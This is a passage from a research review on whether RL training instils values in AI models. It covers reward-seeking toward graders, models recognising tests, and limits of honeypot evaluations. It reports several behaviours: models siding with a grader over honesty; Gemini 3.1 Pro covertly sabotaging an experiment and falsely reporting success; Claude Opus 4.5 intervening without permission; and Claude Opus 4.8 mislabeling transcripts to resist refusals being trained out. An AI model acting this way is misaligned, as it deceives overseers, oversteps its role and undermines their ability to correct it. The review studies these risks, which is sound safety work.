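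Evidence about harmful fine-tuning is weaker. After training on bad medical advice, the model with beneficial-trait RL lost 0.08 on a general misalignment test, while the comparison model lost 0.36. But the comparison model in this experiment had not had any RL, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of RL of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change.

None of these experiments compares RL with SFT on good responses to the same conversations, so they don't establish that RL is better at teaching values. The special data worked without prior training on synthetic documents. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

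### When the model learns to please its grader

RL can fail in its own characteristic way, by teaching a model to seek the grader's approval. Seeking approval looks the same as doing what the developers intend until the two conflict. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its actions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They used synthetic documents to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is the difference between

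$$P(\text{break promise} \mid \text{grader rewards completion}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{break promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

A model that sided with the grader would have a positive difference, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative one.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The rates were 40% and 24% at an early checkpoint and 87% and 9% at a late one, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model could be very honest, but largely when it believed honesty would earn the reward. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's side from 33 to 86 points.

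A model's ability to recognise what evaluators want can make both training and testing less reliable. When a developer trains the model to stop misbehaving, it may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. It could then pass a honeypot evaluation because it recognises what the evaluators want, but behave differently where it expects no oversight.

SFT on fixed demonstrations offers some protection because it doesn't reward a model for guessing a grader's wishes. That protection is limited, because the demonstrations may come from a reward-seeking model and developers now nearly always follow SFT with RL. Højmark and colleagues studied models before safety training, so their results don't show how often released models behave this way.

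It is also unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the increase.

Theorists are trying to work out when to expect reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes it more likely. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own successful habit. Each habit earns rewards in only a thousandth of the training, whereas trying to work out what the grader will reward could earn them throughout. With only ten kinds of task, each habit would earn rewards in a tenth of the training, so it would be much more likely to persist. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

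In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a more formal approach, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and they tested it on several RL pipelines. Such measurements could help to resolve a tension between two results. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety in safety training improves conduct, while the toy model implies that variety in RL can favour a general strategy of pleasing graders. Both could be true, since a reward-seeking model might do well on the tests that Kutasov and colleagues used.

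### How much honeypots can establish

A good score on a honeypot applies only to that scenario, and researchers still find new failures when they look for them. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for situations in which newer models misbehave. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI company whose managers have decided to go ahead with an experiment despite the model's ethical objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In the transcript that the researchers describe most fully, it replaced a key file with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded.

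No Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment, but several intervened without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 8 of 20 runs, although it had scored 0% on Anthropic's earlier tests of agentic misalignment. Open interference is much less dangerous than covert sabotage, but the earlier score did not mean that the model would leave such decisions to the people in charge.

These rates could overstate misbehavior in some models and understate it in others. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could make those two models look worse than the rest. Each rate also comes from only 20 runs, so a model that never misbehaved could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars.

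Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs, and it sabotaged the experiment about as often in those runs as in the other eight. In other cases, recognising a test could make a model behave better. Højmark and colleagues show a GPT-5.5 transcript in which the model treats a conflict between a grader and users as a test, and sides with the users for that reason. This is why they taught models about the grader through fine-tuning instead of stating its preferences in the prompt.

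To reduce the chance that models would recognise the test, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Those models couldn't know the scenarios in advance, but they might still have found them suspicious. Jagadeesh and colleagues used prompts from real conversations in 16 of their 53 tests. Their model improved on 14 of the 16, but the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. So recognising artificial tests can't explain the whole improvement, but artificial tests may have exaggerated it.

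Most of the positive results also come from companies testing their own models. Developers have access that outsiders lack, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published unfavourable findings along with favourable ones. But they choose the scenarios and the training data, much of which remains private. Outside attempts to repeat OpenAI's two RL studies had mixed results, which makes independent tests of the Claude findings more important.

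A final experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows that a value can hold under pressure and still lead a model to give wrong answers. They gave models transcripts in which a Claude assistant refused to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The models had to label whether the assistant had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when told that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 3.3% when told that the "compliant" label would be used that way.

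The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, so the model was responding to the consequences of its label. That is close to a general preference, and it appeared in an unfamiliar task without any instruction. But the model acted on it by giving a false answer, which conflicts with the honesty that Anthropic also tries to teach. A forced choice doesn't fully explain the false answers, because the model still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls when the researchers let it decline to label a transcript. The experiment can't separate the effect of SFT from that of the model's other training.
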